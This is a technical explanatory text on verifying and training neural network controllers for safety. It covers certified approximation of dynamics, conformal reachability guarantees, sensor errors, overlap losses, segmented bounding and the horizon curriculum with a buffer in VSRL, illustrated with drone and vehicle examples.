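Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, prove a limit on the error of a neural network that approximates the dynamics. They first train the network to minimize the average error over a batch of states plus 0.001 times the largest error in the batch. The second term matters because the average can be low even when a few errors are large.

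They then divide the region of interest into boxes. In each box they replace the true dynamics with a linear approximation around its centre, and compute an interval, called the remainder, that is certain to contain the approximation's error. The verifier Marabou then searches for a state where the network could differ from the approximation, including its remainder, by e or more. If there is none, the limit holds throughout the box. If Marabou finds one, the program computes the network's true error there. An error above e refutes the limit. Otherwise the remainder was too loose, and the program splits the box and tries again.

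Suppose, for example, that the program approximates the sine of the tilt angle with a tangent on each box. On a box with half-width r, the tangent is off by at most r²/2 in either direction, so the remainder has a width of r². The program splits any box whose remainder is wider than e. With e = 0.001, the half-width must be at most about 0.032, and covering tilts from −60 to 60 degrees takes 34 boxes. Nonlinear terms in several variables multiply such counts, and Mathiesen and colleagues report results for systems with up to seven dimensions. They also note that e can differ from box to box, so a poor fit in one region need not loosen the bounds everywhere.

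The method needs linear upper and lower bounds on the true dynamics in every box, but not the exact equations. The designer can derive these bounds from equations, or from logged data with an added assumption, such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change between recorded states. If the equations leave out wind or drag, e leaves them out too, but the linear bounds can include an extra disturbance of known size.

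*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to networks that learn reachable sets directly. A solver bounds the network's error over the whole domain, and any counterexamples it finds go back into training.

### Bounding the error statistically

Even when the equations for a system's dynamics are unknown, data can support a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCORS, a method that provides such a guarantee for unknown dynamics that may also be random.

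They first train a neural model on runs with random actions. During reinforcement learning they keep updating it on runs with the latest controller, so that the data cover the states the controller visits. The training loss gives more weight to variables that matter for safety. In a task where a cart must balance a pole, the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of vertical and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre. Each limit on the angle multiplies the angle's weight by 1 + 1/0.2 = 6, and each limit on the cart's position multiplies the position's weight by about 1.4.

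The error limits come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Suppose a program runs the machine many times, compares each run with the model's prediction, and sorts the errors by size. A limit that covers slightly more than 90% of the recorded errors will cover the error in a new run with at least 90% probability, provided the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The program measures the error of the k-step prediction directly, so it does not need L or a limit on the one-step error.

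The limits must hold at all K steps at once. One approach is to divide the permitted 10% failure probability among the steps. With 1,000 calibration runs and 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%, and its limit is the second-largest of the 1,000 errors. With this approach, 1,000 runs are too few to give any finite limit beyond 100 steps. Cleaveland and colleagues instead give each run a single score, the largest of its weighted errors over all steps. Ma and colleagues use 100 runs to choose the weights and the other 900 to set the limit, which is the 811th-smallest score. The two approaches gave nearly the same results in most tasks.

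The limits form a tube around each predicted trajectory. Ma and colleagues draw N = 2,000 new start states and count the number |V| whose tube stays clear of the unsafe set through step K. Their theorem then says that the probability of a safe K-step run is at least

$$\left(\frac{|V|}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

Here α = 0.1 is the permitted failure rate of the tubes, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky sample of start states. With these settings the square root is 0.03, so even if all 2,000 tubes are clear, the guarantee is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. A controller that crashes in one run out of ten would be consistent with that guarantee. Setting α and δ to 0.01 and drawing 100,000 start states would raise the highest possible guarantee to 97.5%, but a smaller α widens the tubes, so fewer would be clear.

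The theorem also requires the tubes to have 90% coverage from every start state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average, so coverage could be perfect from easy starts and much lower from hard ones. Average coverage is enough if we instead add the probability that a tube is not clear to the probability that a run leaves its tube. If a fraction x of start states have clear tubes, the probability of a safe run is then at least x − α, whereas the theorem gives x(1 − α). The difference is tiny when almost every tube is clear, but at x = 0.5 and α = 0.1 the bound falls from 45% to 40%.

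Sorting errors is not differentiable, so during training Ma and colleagues use another network to predict the tube's width. They train it to keep the tube narrow while covering at least 90% of observed transitions. The controller's loss includes the worst safety violation anywhere in the tube, and the target horizon lengthens as training proceeds. The guarantee comes from the calibration after training, so these steps need not be rigorous.

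They test ReCORS on seven tasks. The first four are pole balancing, lane following, planar quadrotor flight and 3D quadrotor flight. In the fifth, the planar quadrotor must stay at least 0.5 metres from moving obstacles. The last two come from a public benchmark. In one, a car with 72 observed variables must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and in the other, a two-legged runner with 17 observed variables must keep to a speed limit. In all seven tasks, the system treated as unknown is a simulator.

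For comparison, they apply the same statistical check to controllers from five other safe reinforcement learning methods. In pole balancing, none of the five has a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS's guarantee stays high for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). On the two quadrotor tasks with simpler constraints, two of the five match ReCORS's verified horizon, but only because their drones learn to stay roughly in place, and they earn almost no reward. On other tasks, some of the five earn more reward than ReCORS but are much less safe.

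VSRL is not among the five, and the published numbers don't allow a fair comparison. The planar quadrotor in the ReCORS experiments weighs about twice as much as VSRL's and always starts level and at rest, while VSRL has to cover a range of initial tilts and speeds. VSRL also gives a different kind of guarantee, which covers every start state but only in the model. ReCORS's guarantee applies to the system that produced the data, but it holds only with a certain probability and only while conditions stay as they were during calibration. A stronger wind, a different mix of start states or further training of the controller would each require new calibration runs.

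### Sensor errors and disturbances

An error box can represent wind as well as model error, since both change the next state. A sensor error instead changes the state that the controller receives. Suppose the corridor drone measures its position as x + ν, with ν between −0.1 and 0.1. Its next position is then 0.5x − 0.5ν, so the drone may never settle on the centre line, but once it is within 0.1 of the line it stays within that distance.

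Wu and colleagues assume that the controller receives the exact state, and Ma and colleagues call the same assumption the most important open problem in their own work. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) removes this assumption. It combines the sensor, state estimator and controller into one closed loop whose only outside inputs are disturbances and estimation errors, then looks for the worst possible sequence of both. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this by working backwards from the final time to compute, for every state on a grid, the smallest distance from danger that the worst sequence could force within the horizon. If the controller is a neural network, alpha,beta-CROWN first bounds the actions it could take given the possible estimation errors.

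In one case study, Lin and colleagues considered an aircraft taxiing at five metres a second. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and the aircraft must stay within ten metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. They set limits on the network's errors using a test set of simulated runway images. They could prove the aircraft safe from its start state when the limits covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the proof failed for the original controller but succeeded for other settings of its two gains.

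Even with a coverage of 99.68%, errors outside the limits can occur during a run because the aircraft uses many images. At ten images a second, a 20-second run would use 200, and on average 0.64 of them would have an error outside the limits. Such an error need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies once one occurs.

Their second study involves a rover that navigates by camera in the dark. Its position estimates get worse until it switches on its headlights. For each grid state they also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors, using a controller they could analyse without loose bounds. The simulations missed many start states from which the worst-case errors lead to a collision.

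In a simpler rover task, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, which represents reachable sets by simple shapes. The set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. NNV enclosed the reachable set in a box after every step, so part of the difference comes from the same effect that made the rotating square grow. The number of grid points in their method grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per dimension, a rover with three state variables needs a million points and a 3D quadrotor with twelve needs 10²⁴. The solver also approximates the answer between grid points, which adds numerical error.

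Shen and Chou put sensing errors, model errors and disturbances into a single box around the robot's estimated state at the start of each plan, and have also tried this on hardware. The box alone covers only errors already present when planning begins, so a guarantee about the real robot must also allow for new errors at later steps. Replanning often from fresh measurements limits how long these can accumulate.

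### Between the time steps

VSRL's proof doesn't cover the motion between checks. The method of Lin and colleagues does, because it works in continuous time, and so do the Taylor models of Shen and Chou. In Shen and Chou's tool, the controller picks an action at regular intervals and holds it until it picks the next one. The tool bounds each action once, then follows the equations of motion through the interval.

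A discrete-time proof can cover the gaps between time steps with a safety margin. If the drone never moves faster than v and each step lasts Δ seconds, it is always within Δ/2 seconds of a check, and so within vΔ/2 of a position the verifier has examined. Enlarging every obstacle by that distance rules out collisions between checks. At two units a second and 0.02 seconds per step, the margin is 0.02 units, less than half the 0.05 needed for a one-step model error of 0.001 over 50 steps with L = 1. The speed limit must also hold between steps, which F doesn't describe, so it has to come from physical limits on the drone's speed or acceleration.

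## Training the controller against the bounds

Once the designer has chosen the dynamics model F, VSRL's training program differentiates the verifier's bounds through both F and the controller but updates only the controller's weights. If it could also change F, it could remove an overlap between the bounds and an obstacle by making F wrong. Shen and Chou train dynamics models to be easy to bound, but they keep a prediction loss so that the model still has to fit the data.

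### Why training starts from a working controller

Wu and colleagues first train a controller with an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from sampled runs and does not use the bounds. They also split the start region into a grid of cells. In the instructions they published with their code, the user generates the grid, trains the plain controller, and then loads it and switches on the bounds, all as separate steps.

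Training against the bounds from the start would be hard because a random controller pushes the drone in arbitrary directions. Its boxes spread, and after a few dozen steps a single box may cover the goal and every obstacle. Such a box barely indicates which way the drone should fly. The easiest way to shrink it may be to make the controller react less to the state, which pushes training towards a controller that does nothing useful. A pretrained controller already flies around most obstacles, so its boxes tend to overlap them only slightly and from one side, and a small change of course can clear them.

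*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains a controller from random weights without a reward. The loss depends only on the distance from each box's centre to the goal, the box's overlap with obstacles, and the box's size. In the main example, a vehicle has to travel from near (0, 1) to a goal at (7, 7) past two obstacles, and training takes 20,000 epochs. The final controller reaches the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes miss both obstacles.

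A random start is easier in this example for two reasons. First, Chaudhury and colleagues draw the initial weights from a tenth of the usual range, so with four layers of weights, the action depends on the state only about a ten-thousandth as strongly as usual. Second, the actions are the vehicle's speed and turning rate, so a controller that outputs almost nothing leaves the vehicle and its box roughly where they started. VSRL's quadrotors have no such safe default because they fall when their motors produce no thrust.

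### The overlap cost

The bound loss has to measure how far a box reaches into the unsafe set, in a form that a program can differentiate. Suppose that one state variable must stay out of the interval [a, b] and that the verifier's box for it runs from lb to ub. Wu and colleagues give this cost as an example:

$$C=\max(ub-a,\,0)\cdot\max(b-lb,\,0).$$

The first factor is zero if the box lies below the obstacle, and the second is zero if the box lies above it, so the cost is positive only when the box and the obstacle overlap.

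If the obstacle is at [0.6, 0.7] and the box is [0.2, 0.65], the factors are 0.05 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.025. The derivative is 0.5 with respect to ub and −0.05 with respect to lb, so the gradient acts ten times as strongly on the upper bound. This is useful because the upper bound has to fall by only 0.05 for the box to clear the obstacle, whereas the lower bound would have to rise by 0.5.

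It also helps to describe the box by its centre c and half-width r. If o is the centre of the obstacle, then wherever the two overlap

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial c}=-2\,(c-o),\qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial r}=(b-a)+(ub-lb).$$

Gradient descent therefore moves the centre of the box away from the centre of the obstacle and also narrows the box. In the example, the derivatives are 0.45 for moving the box and 0.55 for narrowing it. The derivative for narrowing is always larger in magnitude, because the centres of two overlapping intervals are less than half their combined width apart. The difference is much greater for a very wide box. With a box of [−2, 3], the derivatives are 0.3 and 5.1, so the training signal to shrink the box is 17 times as strong as the signal to steer. This is another reason to start with a controller whose boxes are fairly tight.

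The gradient does not push a box centred exactly on the obstacle to either side. Narrowing the box cannot bring the loss to zero, since even a single point at 0.65 has a loss of 0.05 × 0.05. If the drones from one cell pass the obstacle on both sides, the program has to split the cell.

Chaudhury and colleagues measure the volume of the overlap. In the one-variable example this is a length of 0.05, which changes with ub but not with lb. Once a box covers the whole obstacle, small changes to either end leave the overlap the same, so this term has zero gradient and the other terms must first narrow the box. Wu and colleagues' product keeps growing as the box widens, so it has a nonzero gradient whenever the box and the obstacle overlap.

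Earlier work that trained controllers against reachable sets estimated gradients numerically, by changing the weights slightly and recomputing the sets. Chaudhury and colleagues report that training on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, took 188 seconds with numerical estimates and 45 seconds with differentiable bounds. In the vehicle task, their controller trained with numerical estimates remained sensitive to the initial state.

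### Weighing the bounds against the reward

VSRL adds the bound loss to the ordinary one:

$$L=L_{\text{SafeRL}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{Bound}}.$$

The program computes $L_{\text{SafeRL}}$ from sampled runs, as in pretraining, so this term still favours high reward and few observed violations. $L_{\text{Bound}}$ adds up the overlap penalties of the cells that the verifier cannot yet prove safe at the current step and of some cells stored from earlier steps. It is zero when none of these cells' boxes overlap the unsafe set. After each update, the program bounds the grid again with the new weights to find which cells' boxes still overlap the unsafe set.

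As training succeeds, $L_{\text{Bound}}$ shrinks, because fewer cells overlap and the remaining overlaps get smaller. With a fixed λ, the reward would come to dominate and the last small overlaps might never disappear. A single one is enough to block the proof. Wu and colleagues therefore recompute the weight as

$$\lambda=\min\!\left(\lambda_{\max},\; a_r\,\frac{L_{\text{SafeRL}}}{L_{\text{Bound}}}\right),$$

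where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $a_r$ are constants that the designer chooses.

Suppose $L_{\text{SafeRL}}=2$ and $a_r=0.5$. When $L_{\text{Bound}}$ is 0.025, λ is 40 and the weighted bound term equals 1. When $L_{\text{Bound}}$ falls to 0.0025, λ rises to 400 and the weighted term still equals 1. With a fixed weight of 40, it would be 0.1. Without a cap, λ would grow without limit as $L_{\text{Bound}}$ approached zero, and a negligible overlap could disrupt the controller's training. With a cap of 1,000, the weighted term starts to fall once $L_{\text{Bound}}$ drops below 0.001.

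The program must treat λ as a constant when it differentiates the loss. Otherwise $L_{\text{Bound}}$ would cancel with the $L_{\text{Bound}}$ in the denominator of λ, leaving $a_r L_{\text{SafeRL}}$ and no gradient from the bounds. Reinforcement learning losses can also be negative, which could make λ negative, and overlap would then lower the loss. Wu and colleagues write that they base λ on the magnitudes of the two losses, which avoids this problem if they mean absolute values.

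They also clip $L_{\text{Bound}}$ to a reasonable range to keep training stable, because loose bounds can become enormous over many steps. In the corridor example, the interval bounds grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, so the half-width would exceed 600 million after 50 steps. The formula for λ scales such values down, but a loss that varies by many orders of magnitude between updates can still make training erratic. Clipping usually replaces every value above a limit with the limit, which makes the gradient zero there. With this kind of clipping, a controller whose loss started above the limit would learn nothing from the bounds.

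Wu and colleagues mention one more term when describing the lane-following task, a large penalty on unsafe states that they use while training with the bound loss. $L_{\text{Bound}}$ covers the current step and some earlier ones, but the penalty applies to unsafe states anywhere in a sampled run, including steps that training has not yet tried to verify. It discourages the controller from meeting the bounds at the current step in a way that leads to reaching unsafe states later.

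None of these terms guarantees that the trained controller will meet its specification because, as Chaudhury and colleagues point out, penalties in a loss are soft. When a controller falls short, they suggest bounding several steps together or training different controllers for different parts of the start region, and VSRL does both. The proof always comes from running the verifier on the finished controller, so a poor choice of λ can waste training time but cannot produce a false proof.

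### What bound training does to the controller

Training can remove an overlap by changing how the drone flies. It can move a bundle of trajectories further from the obstacle, or narrow the bundle by making the trajectories from one cell converge. It can also leave the trajectories as they are and reduce the gap between the true reachable set and the verifier's box.

The corridor shows how that last change is possible. The original controller used two ReLUs whose inputs changed sign at the centre line. Compare it with

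$$\pi(x)=0.5-0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x+1).$$

For every x in the start region [−1, 1], the input x + 1 is nonnegative, so the ReLU passes it through unchanged and the action is −0.5x, as before. The drone therefore flies the same path from every start state. The verifier no longer has to relax the ReLU, so linear bounds give the true set, [−0.5, 0.5], whatever the slope. With the original controller and a slope of 0, they gave [−1, 1]. The two controllers act differently only to the left of −1, where the new one never pushes harder than 0.5.

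Chaudhury and colleagues observed a similar effect in training. They trained two controllers for the same vehicle task, one with a weight of 4 on the volume of the boxes and the other with a weight of 0.05. Sampled trajectories from the two were almost identical, but the boxes for the first were much tighter. The comparison covers only one pair of controllers and is presented as a plot, but it suggests that some of the looseness in a bound comes from how a network happens to represent its behaviour, and that training can remove it with little change to that behaviour.

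Training for tighter bounds sometimes reduces reward. A controller that turns hard left from one start and hard right from a nearby one is difficult to bound, because small differences in state lead to large differences in action. Bound training favours gentler responses, which may take longer to reach the goal. If the sharper controller was already safe, switching to the slower one makes verification easier but doesn't improve safety.

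Something like this may have happened in the lane-following task. VSRL's average reward there was 214, compared with 326 to 383 for the six other methods Wu and colleagues tested. Those methods already kept the car safe in more than 99.9% of sampled episodes, so there was little unsafe behaviour left to remove. Wu and colleagues do not report their controller's reward before bound training, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the bounds. They found no comparable loss in the other four tasks. In the instructions with their code, they tell users to stop training if the reward drops significantly, which leaves users to judge the trade-off.

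### Whether tighter bounds train better networks

Work on image classifiers has shown that training against tighter bounds can give worse results. Researchers train these classifiers against bounds on the network's output so that they can prove its answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes how training with intervals often gives better results than training with CROWN or a zonotope method, although those two methods usually give tighter bounds.

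*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the shape of the loss. Its example is a one-neuron network, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the trained weight. The smallest-area rule described earlier sets the slope of the ReLU's lower line. This gives a slope of 1 and a lower bound on y of w when w > 0, and a slope of 0 and a lower bound of 1 when w ≤ 0.

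The bound therefore jumps from almost 0 to 1 as w falls past zero. Suppose a program starts at w = 0.1 and follows the gradient to raise the lower bound. The gradient points towards larger w, so the program reaches a bound of 1 only at w = 1, although a small step below zero would have given the same bound. Interval bounds don't jump like this. Tuning the slope, as alpha-CROWN does, would also remove the jump here, because a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of 1 for every w from −1 to 1.

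Balauca and colleagues smooth the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps into slopes. They compared training with gradients of the original loss and of the smoothed loss. The table gives the percentage of images that each network provably classified correctly. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the ReLUs' input ranges and linear bounds for the output.

| Bounds used in training | Plain gradients | Smoothed loss |
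|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.71 |
| CROWN | 90.04 | 91.88 |

Intervals, the loosest bounds, gave the best network with plain gradients but the worst with smoothing, where CROWN gave the best. CROWN with smoothing improved on ordinary interval training by only 0.65 percentage points, but the result supports the explanation that tight bounds are harder to optimise, not worse in themselves. Too much smoothing flattens the loss until its minimum disappears, so the amount needs tuning.

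The most successful classifiers are trained on both bounds and sampled failures. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes a family of losses with a weight α that ranges from 0, which trains only on the worst inputs an attack algorithm can find, to 1, which trains only on the bounds. Training only on attacks produces networks that perform well but can't be verified in a reasonable time, while training only on bounds produces networks that are easy to verify but make more mistakes on ordinary images. Intermediate values of α work better, especially when the final check uses branch and bound and can tolerate somewhat looser bounds. De Palma improves the results further by training the network to imitate the internal features of a second network trained only on attacks. Provable robustness still significantly reduces ordinary accuracy.

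VSRL's loss similarly combines a term for sampled runs with a term for bounds, and its training also starts from a pretrained network that performs well but has not been verified. The preference for intervals is less likely to apply to controllers, because a control loop feeds each box into the next step, while a classifier processes its input only once. In the corridor, steering harder only loosened the interval bounds, so no amount of training could use them to show that the drone approaches the centre line. Wu and colleagues use linear bounds and do not test looser ones, so their results do not show whether a milder form of the paradox affects controllers.

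### Bounding a long horizon in segments

Training against the box at step k requires computing how that box depends on the controller's weights. Backpropagation does this by storing the calculation's intermediate results until it has used them to find the gradient. Here the calculation includes k copies of both networks and the extra passes that bound each ReLU's input, so memory use grows with k. Wu and colleagues write that it soon exceeds the memory of a typical graphics processor.

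Their solution, which they call incremental verification, is to verify the steps in segments. The program chooses intermediate steps $0<k_1<k_2<\dots<k_n=k$. It bounds the first $k_1$ steps together, encloses the result in a box, and uses that box as the start region for the next segment, repeating this until it reaches step $k$. For training, it stores the calculation only for the last segment, from $k_{n-1}$ to $k$, so the memory needed depends on the length of that segment and not on $k$.

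The program treats the box at step $k_{n-1}$ as fixed, so the gradient now covers only the actions in the last segment and cannot show that the drone should have braked earlier. At 0.02 seconds per step, a five-step segment lasts 0.1 seconds. Even a drone that could accelerate at 10 units per second squared in any direction could shift its final position by only about 0.05 units in that time, compared with about 0.8 units over a 20-step segment. If the box at the start of a short segment is already close to a wall and moving towards it, there may be no actions within the segment that keep the box clear of the wall.

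Wu and colleagues give this as a reason for using segments of several steps, whereas traditional methods usually advance one step at a time. Looking several steps ahead makes training less likely to get stuck in that position. The truncated gradient also leaves out how a weight change affects earlier segments. Because the same weights control every step, a change that helps in the last segment also alters the earlier ones, and the effect appears only when the program computes the bounds again.

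Each new box between segments also discards the relation between the variables. For the square that rotated by 45 degrees per step, a new box after every step enlarged the computed width 16-fold in eight steps. A new box after every fourth step adds no width, because four steps make a half-turn and the box then fits the square exactly. A new box after every third step doubles the width over the eight steps, because the first two segments each end with the square standing on a corner. The loss therefore depends on where the segments end as well as on how many there are. In a real control loop, the shapes rarely fit their boxes this well, and longer segments help mainly because they require fewer boxes.

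The resulting bounds are still valid, and Wu and colleagues argue that the box at step $k_{n-1}$ tends to be tight. The same controller acts at every step, so training it to tighten the bounds in one segment tends to tighten them in the others.

Other methods carry the bounds from one step to the next differently. Chaudhury and colleagues form a new box after every step and use the volume term in their loss to keep the boxes small. Shen and Chou keep the linear relation between the variables from step to step, which avoids the loss of precision in the rotation example, although some error still accumulates over long horizons. They also penalise the size of the reachable set during training.

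Wu and colleagues timed 20 training epochs on a single cell of the start region to measure how much time the segments save. They used a desktop computer with one graphics card.

| Task | Steps | Whole horizon at once (seconds) | In segments (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 5 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Lane following | 20 | 185.5 | 24.8 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 20 | 187.1 | 25.5 |
| Planar quadrotor | 20 | 152.1 | 19.6 |
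| 3D quadrotor | 5 | 30.9 | 31.0 |
| 3D quadrotor | 8 | 403.6 | 49.9 |

Using segments makes almost no difference to the computation time at five steps, but it makes the computation seven to eight times as fast at the longest horizons tested. For lane following, going from 5 to 20 steps multiplies the time by 2.6 with segments and by 19 without them. The factor of 19 is close to the 16 that would result if the work grew with the square of the horizon.

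The 3D quadrotor's training times grow much faster than the square of the horizon. Without segments, adding the eighth step multiplied the time by 2.7. If each further step did the same, training one cell for 20 epochs at 15 steps, the horizon VSRL eventually verified, would take about five days. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why training on the whole horizon at once was impractical. The comparison covers only speed, not whether controllers trained with truncated gradients are as good as those trained on the full calculation. That could have been tested for short horizons.

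In Wu and colleagues' method section, the technique passes boxes from one segment to the next within a single verification run. In their abstract, they say it reuses information from earlier runs, and in their list of contributions they say it exploits the small changes that each training update makes to the controller. Both descriptions suggest that the verifier keeps results from before an update and adjusts them afterwards. But those earlier boxes would not in general be valid for the new weights, so a program that follows the method section has to recompute every segment after each update. The measured savings come from dividing the horizon, which keeps each calculation short.

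## Lengthening the verified horizon in stages

Wu and colleagues train for one verified step, then two, and keep adding steps until they reach K, rather than training against the box at step K from the first update. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which the training task gets harder as training goes on. They credit the idea to *Curriculum Learning*, a 2009 paper by Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston. Practice on easy tasks should give a network a better starting point for hard ones.

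In VSRL's horizon curriculum there are K phases, and phase k aims to prove step k safe for every cell of the start region.

### Why a longer horizon is harder

Any controller that passes verification for k + 1 steps also passes for k steps. Lengthening the horizon can therefore only shrink the set of controllers that pass, which orders the tasks naturally from easy to hard.

The bounds also get looser, because each step deepens the network that the verifier must bound. Suppose the box for one cell starts with a half-width of 0.01 and grows by 10% per step. At step 5 its half-width is 0.016, but at step 50 it is 1.17, so the box is more than 20 times as wide as the narrowest obstacles in the planar quadrotor task. With a box that wide, the overlap cost does little to help the controller steer.

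Success in the early phases can keep the later boxes small. Wu and colleagues argue that proving the earlier steps safe fits the controller closely to the dynamics model, which tightens the bounds. If early training reduced the growth in the example from 10% to 2% per step, the half-width at step 50 would be 0.027, small enough for gradient-based training to move the box clear of an obstacle.

The number of steps is a poorer guide to how hard the flying is. A drone might cross open space for 14 steps and meet its first obstacle at step 15. The first 14 phases might then need no training, while phase 15 needs a lot, because the drone should have started to turn at step 5 and no earlier phase trained it to. VSRL is partly protected against this because the pretrained controller already avoids most obstacles, the sampled runs in the loss continue beyond step k, and the bounds extend several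 steps ahead.

### What happens in a phase

Before the first phase, the program loads the pretrained controller, splits the start region into a grid of cells, and creates an empty list called the buffer. For k = 1, 2, and so on up to K, it then does the following:

1. It sets a counter of training rounds to zero.
2. It bounds the state at step k for every cell and collects the cells whose boxes overlap the unsafe set. It can also split cells further here, up to a fixed limit.
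3. As long as some cells fail and the counter is below a maximum, $n_{\max}$, it runs a round of reinforcement learning with the combined loss from the previous section. It then adds one to the counter and bounds every cell again with the new weights.
4. It finds all cells whose boxes at step k come within a distance ε of the unsafe set, and stores them in the buffer with the number k.

If no cell fails in item 2, the program does no training in that phase. The program moves on to phase k + 1 even if some cells still fail after $n_{\max}$ rounds. Those cells overlap the unsafe set, so their distance from it is zero and item 4 puts them in the buffer, and later phases keep training on them. Because a phase can end with failing cells, the controller at the end of phase K may not be safe for all K steps, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

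The pseudocode is slightly confusing about which states the program collects. It defines the set of failures, $S_{uc}$, as the overlap between the boxes at step k and the unsafe set, so $S_{uc}$ would contain states the drone might be in after k steps. But the loss runs the closed loop forward for k steps from $S_{uc}$, which makes sense only if $S_{uc}$ contains start cells. A reimplementation should use the start cells.

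### Why the program remembers earlier steps

A K-step proof requires the controller to be safe at every step, but an update that steers the drone around an obstacle at step 20 can send it into another at step 7. In many other curricula, only the last and hardest task matters, so it does little harm if the network gets worse at the easy ones.

The buffer is Wu and colleagues' answer to this problem. If $F^i(S)$ stands for the boxes that the verifier computes after i steps from the cells in S, and C is the overlap cost, the bound loss in phase k is

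$$L_{\text{Bound}}=C\big(F^{k}(S_{uc})\big)+\sum_{(S_i,\,i)\,\in\,B} C\big(F^{i}(S_i)\big).$$

The first term covers the cells that fail at the current step. The sum runs over the buffer B, where each entry pairs a group of cells $S_i$ with the earlier step i at which they came close to danger.

In a constructed example, the drones in three cells, A, B and C, start with different positions and speeds. At step 7 they pass a post on their right, which occupies sideways positions of 0.60 and above. At step 8 they pass a post on their left, which occupies sideways positions of 0.25 and below. ε is 0.05. The table gives the verifier's box for the sideways position.

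| Moment | Step bounded | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 7 begins | 7 | [0.22, 0.32] | [0.46, 0.56] | [0.53, 0.63] |
| Phase 7 ends | 7 | [0.20, 0.30] | [0.44, 0.54] | [0.47, 0.57] |
| Phase 8 begins | 8 | [0.18, 0.30] | [0.42, 0.54] | [0.45, 0.57] |
| Phase 8, after one round | 8 | [0.22, 0.34] | [0.46, 0.58] | [0.49, 0.61] |
| Phase 8, after one round | 7 | [0.24, 0.34] | [0.48, 0.58] | [0.51, 0.61] |
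| Phase 8 ends | 8 | [0.26, 0.38] | [0.49, 0.61] | [0.46, 0.58] |
| Phase 8 ends | 7 | [0.28, 0.38] | [0.51, 0.61] | [0.48, 0.58] |

When phase 7 begins, cell C overlaps the right-hand post by 0.03, so the program trains on it. Training moves all three boxes to the left and moves C's the farthest. All three now clear the post, but C clears it by only 0.03, which is less than ε, so the program stores C in the buffer with the number 7. B clears the post by 0.06, so the program doesn't store it.

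In phase 8, cell A overlaps the left-hand post by 0.07. One round of training moves every box 0.04 to the right, which is not enough to clear A and pushes C's box at step 7 back into the right-hand post by 0.01. Because C is in the buffer, the next round's loss includes both overlaps, and the gradient steers A right and C back left. The phase ends with every box at step 8 clear of the post. A clears it by only 0.01, so the program stores A with the number 8.

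Meanwhile, cell B has moved to the right with A, and its box at step 7 now overlaps the right-hand post by 0.01. The program doesn't detect this because phase 8 checks the grid only at step 8 and B is not in the buffer. With an ε of 0.07, phase 7 would have stored B in the buffer, and the program would have detected the overlap.

The phase ends as soon as every cell passes at the current step, regardless of the buffer's cost. If the first round had moved cell A far enough to clear its post, the phase would have ended with cell C still failing at step 7.

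The buffer doesn't enforce a safety margin. A stored cell that comes close to an obstacle without touching it contributes zero loss and zero gradient, so it doesn't affect training until its box overlaps the obstacle. The program uses ε to choose which cells to track, but the loss doesn't keep those cells ε away from the obstacle. A designer who wanted a margin could enlarge the obstacles when computing the buffer's loss.

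For these reasons, ε should be larger than the distance later training is likely to move a box at an earlier step. But a large ε fills the buffer with cells the program has to bound in every round, which slows training. Wu and colleagues do not give values for ε or $n_{\max}$, or report how sensitive the results are to either.

### Grouping the stored steps

To compute the gradient of the buffer's loss, the program has to keep a separate graph of the bound calculation for each stored step. By phase 50, the buffer could hold cells from all 49 earlier steps. If each graph started from step 0, the graph for step i would contain i copies of the closed loop, and the 49 graphs would contain 1,225 copies in total.

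Wu and colleagues therefore combine the cells stored for all steps from $i_1$ to $i_2$ into one entry and build a single graph that runs to $i_2$. With groups of ten steps, phase 50 needs five graphs for the buffer. They end at steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 49 and contain 149 copies of the loop in total. Bounding the horizon in segments shortens each graph further but does not reduce the number of graphs.

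Which collisions the program detects then depends on the steps at which it computes the cost. Suppose a cell entered the buffer because it came close to a post at step 12, and the program merged it into the group for steps 11 to 20. A check at step 20 alone could miss a collision at step 12, because the drone might be well past the post by step 20. Each merged entry still records both $i_1$ and $i_2$, which suggests that the cost covers the whole range, but the paper does not state this explicitly. Covering the range takes little extra computation because the graph for step 20 already passes through step 12.

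### When a phase goes wrong

A phase can run out of attempts while some cells still fail. The code that Wu and colleagues released saves a controller file for each phase and adds "not_verified" to the file's name if any cells failed. Simulating runs from those cells helps show whether the controller has to change or the bounds are just too loose, in which case smaller cells may be enough. More rounds are worth trying if the overlap is still shrinking. If the same cells keep failing, the instructions are to split the start region and continue training separately on each part.

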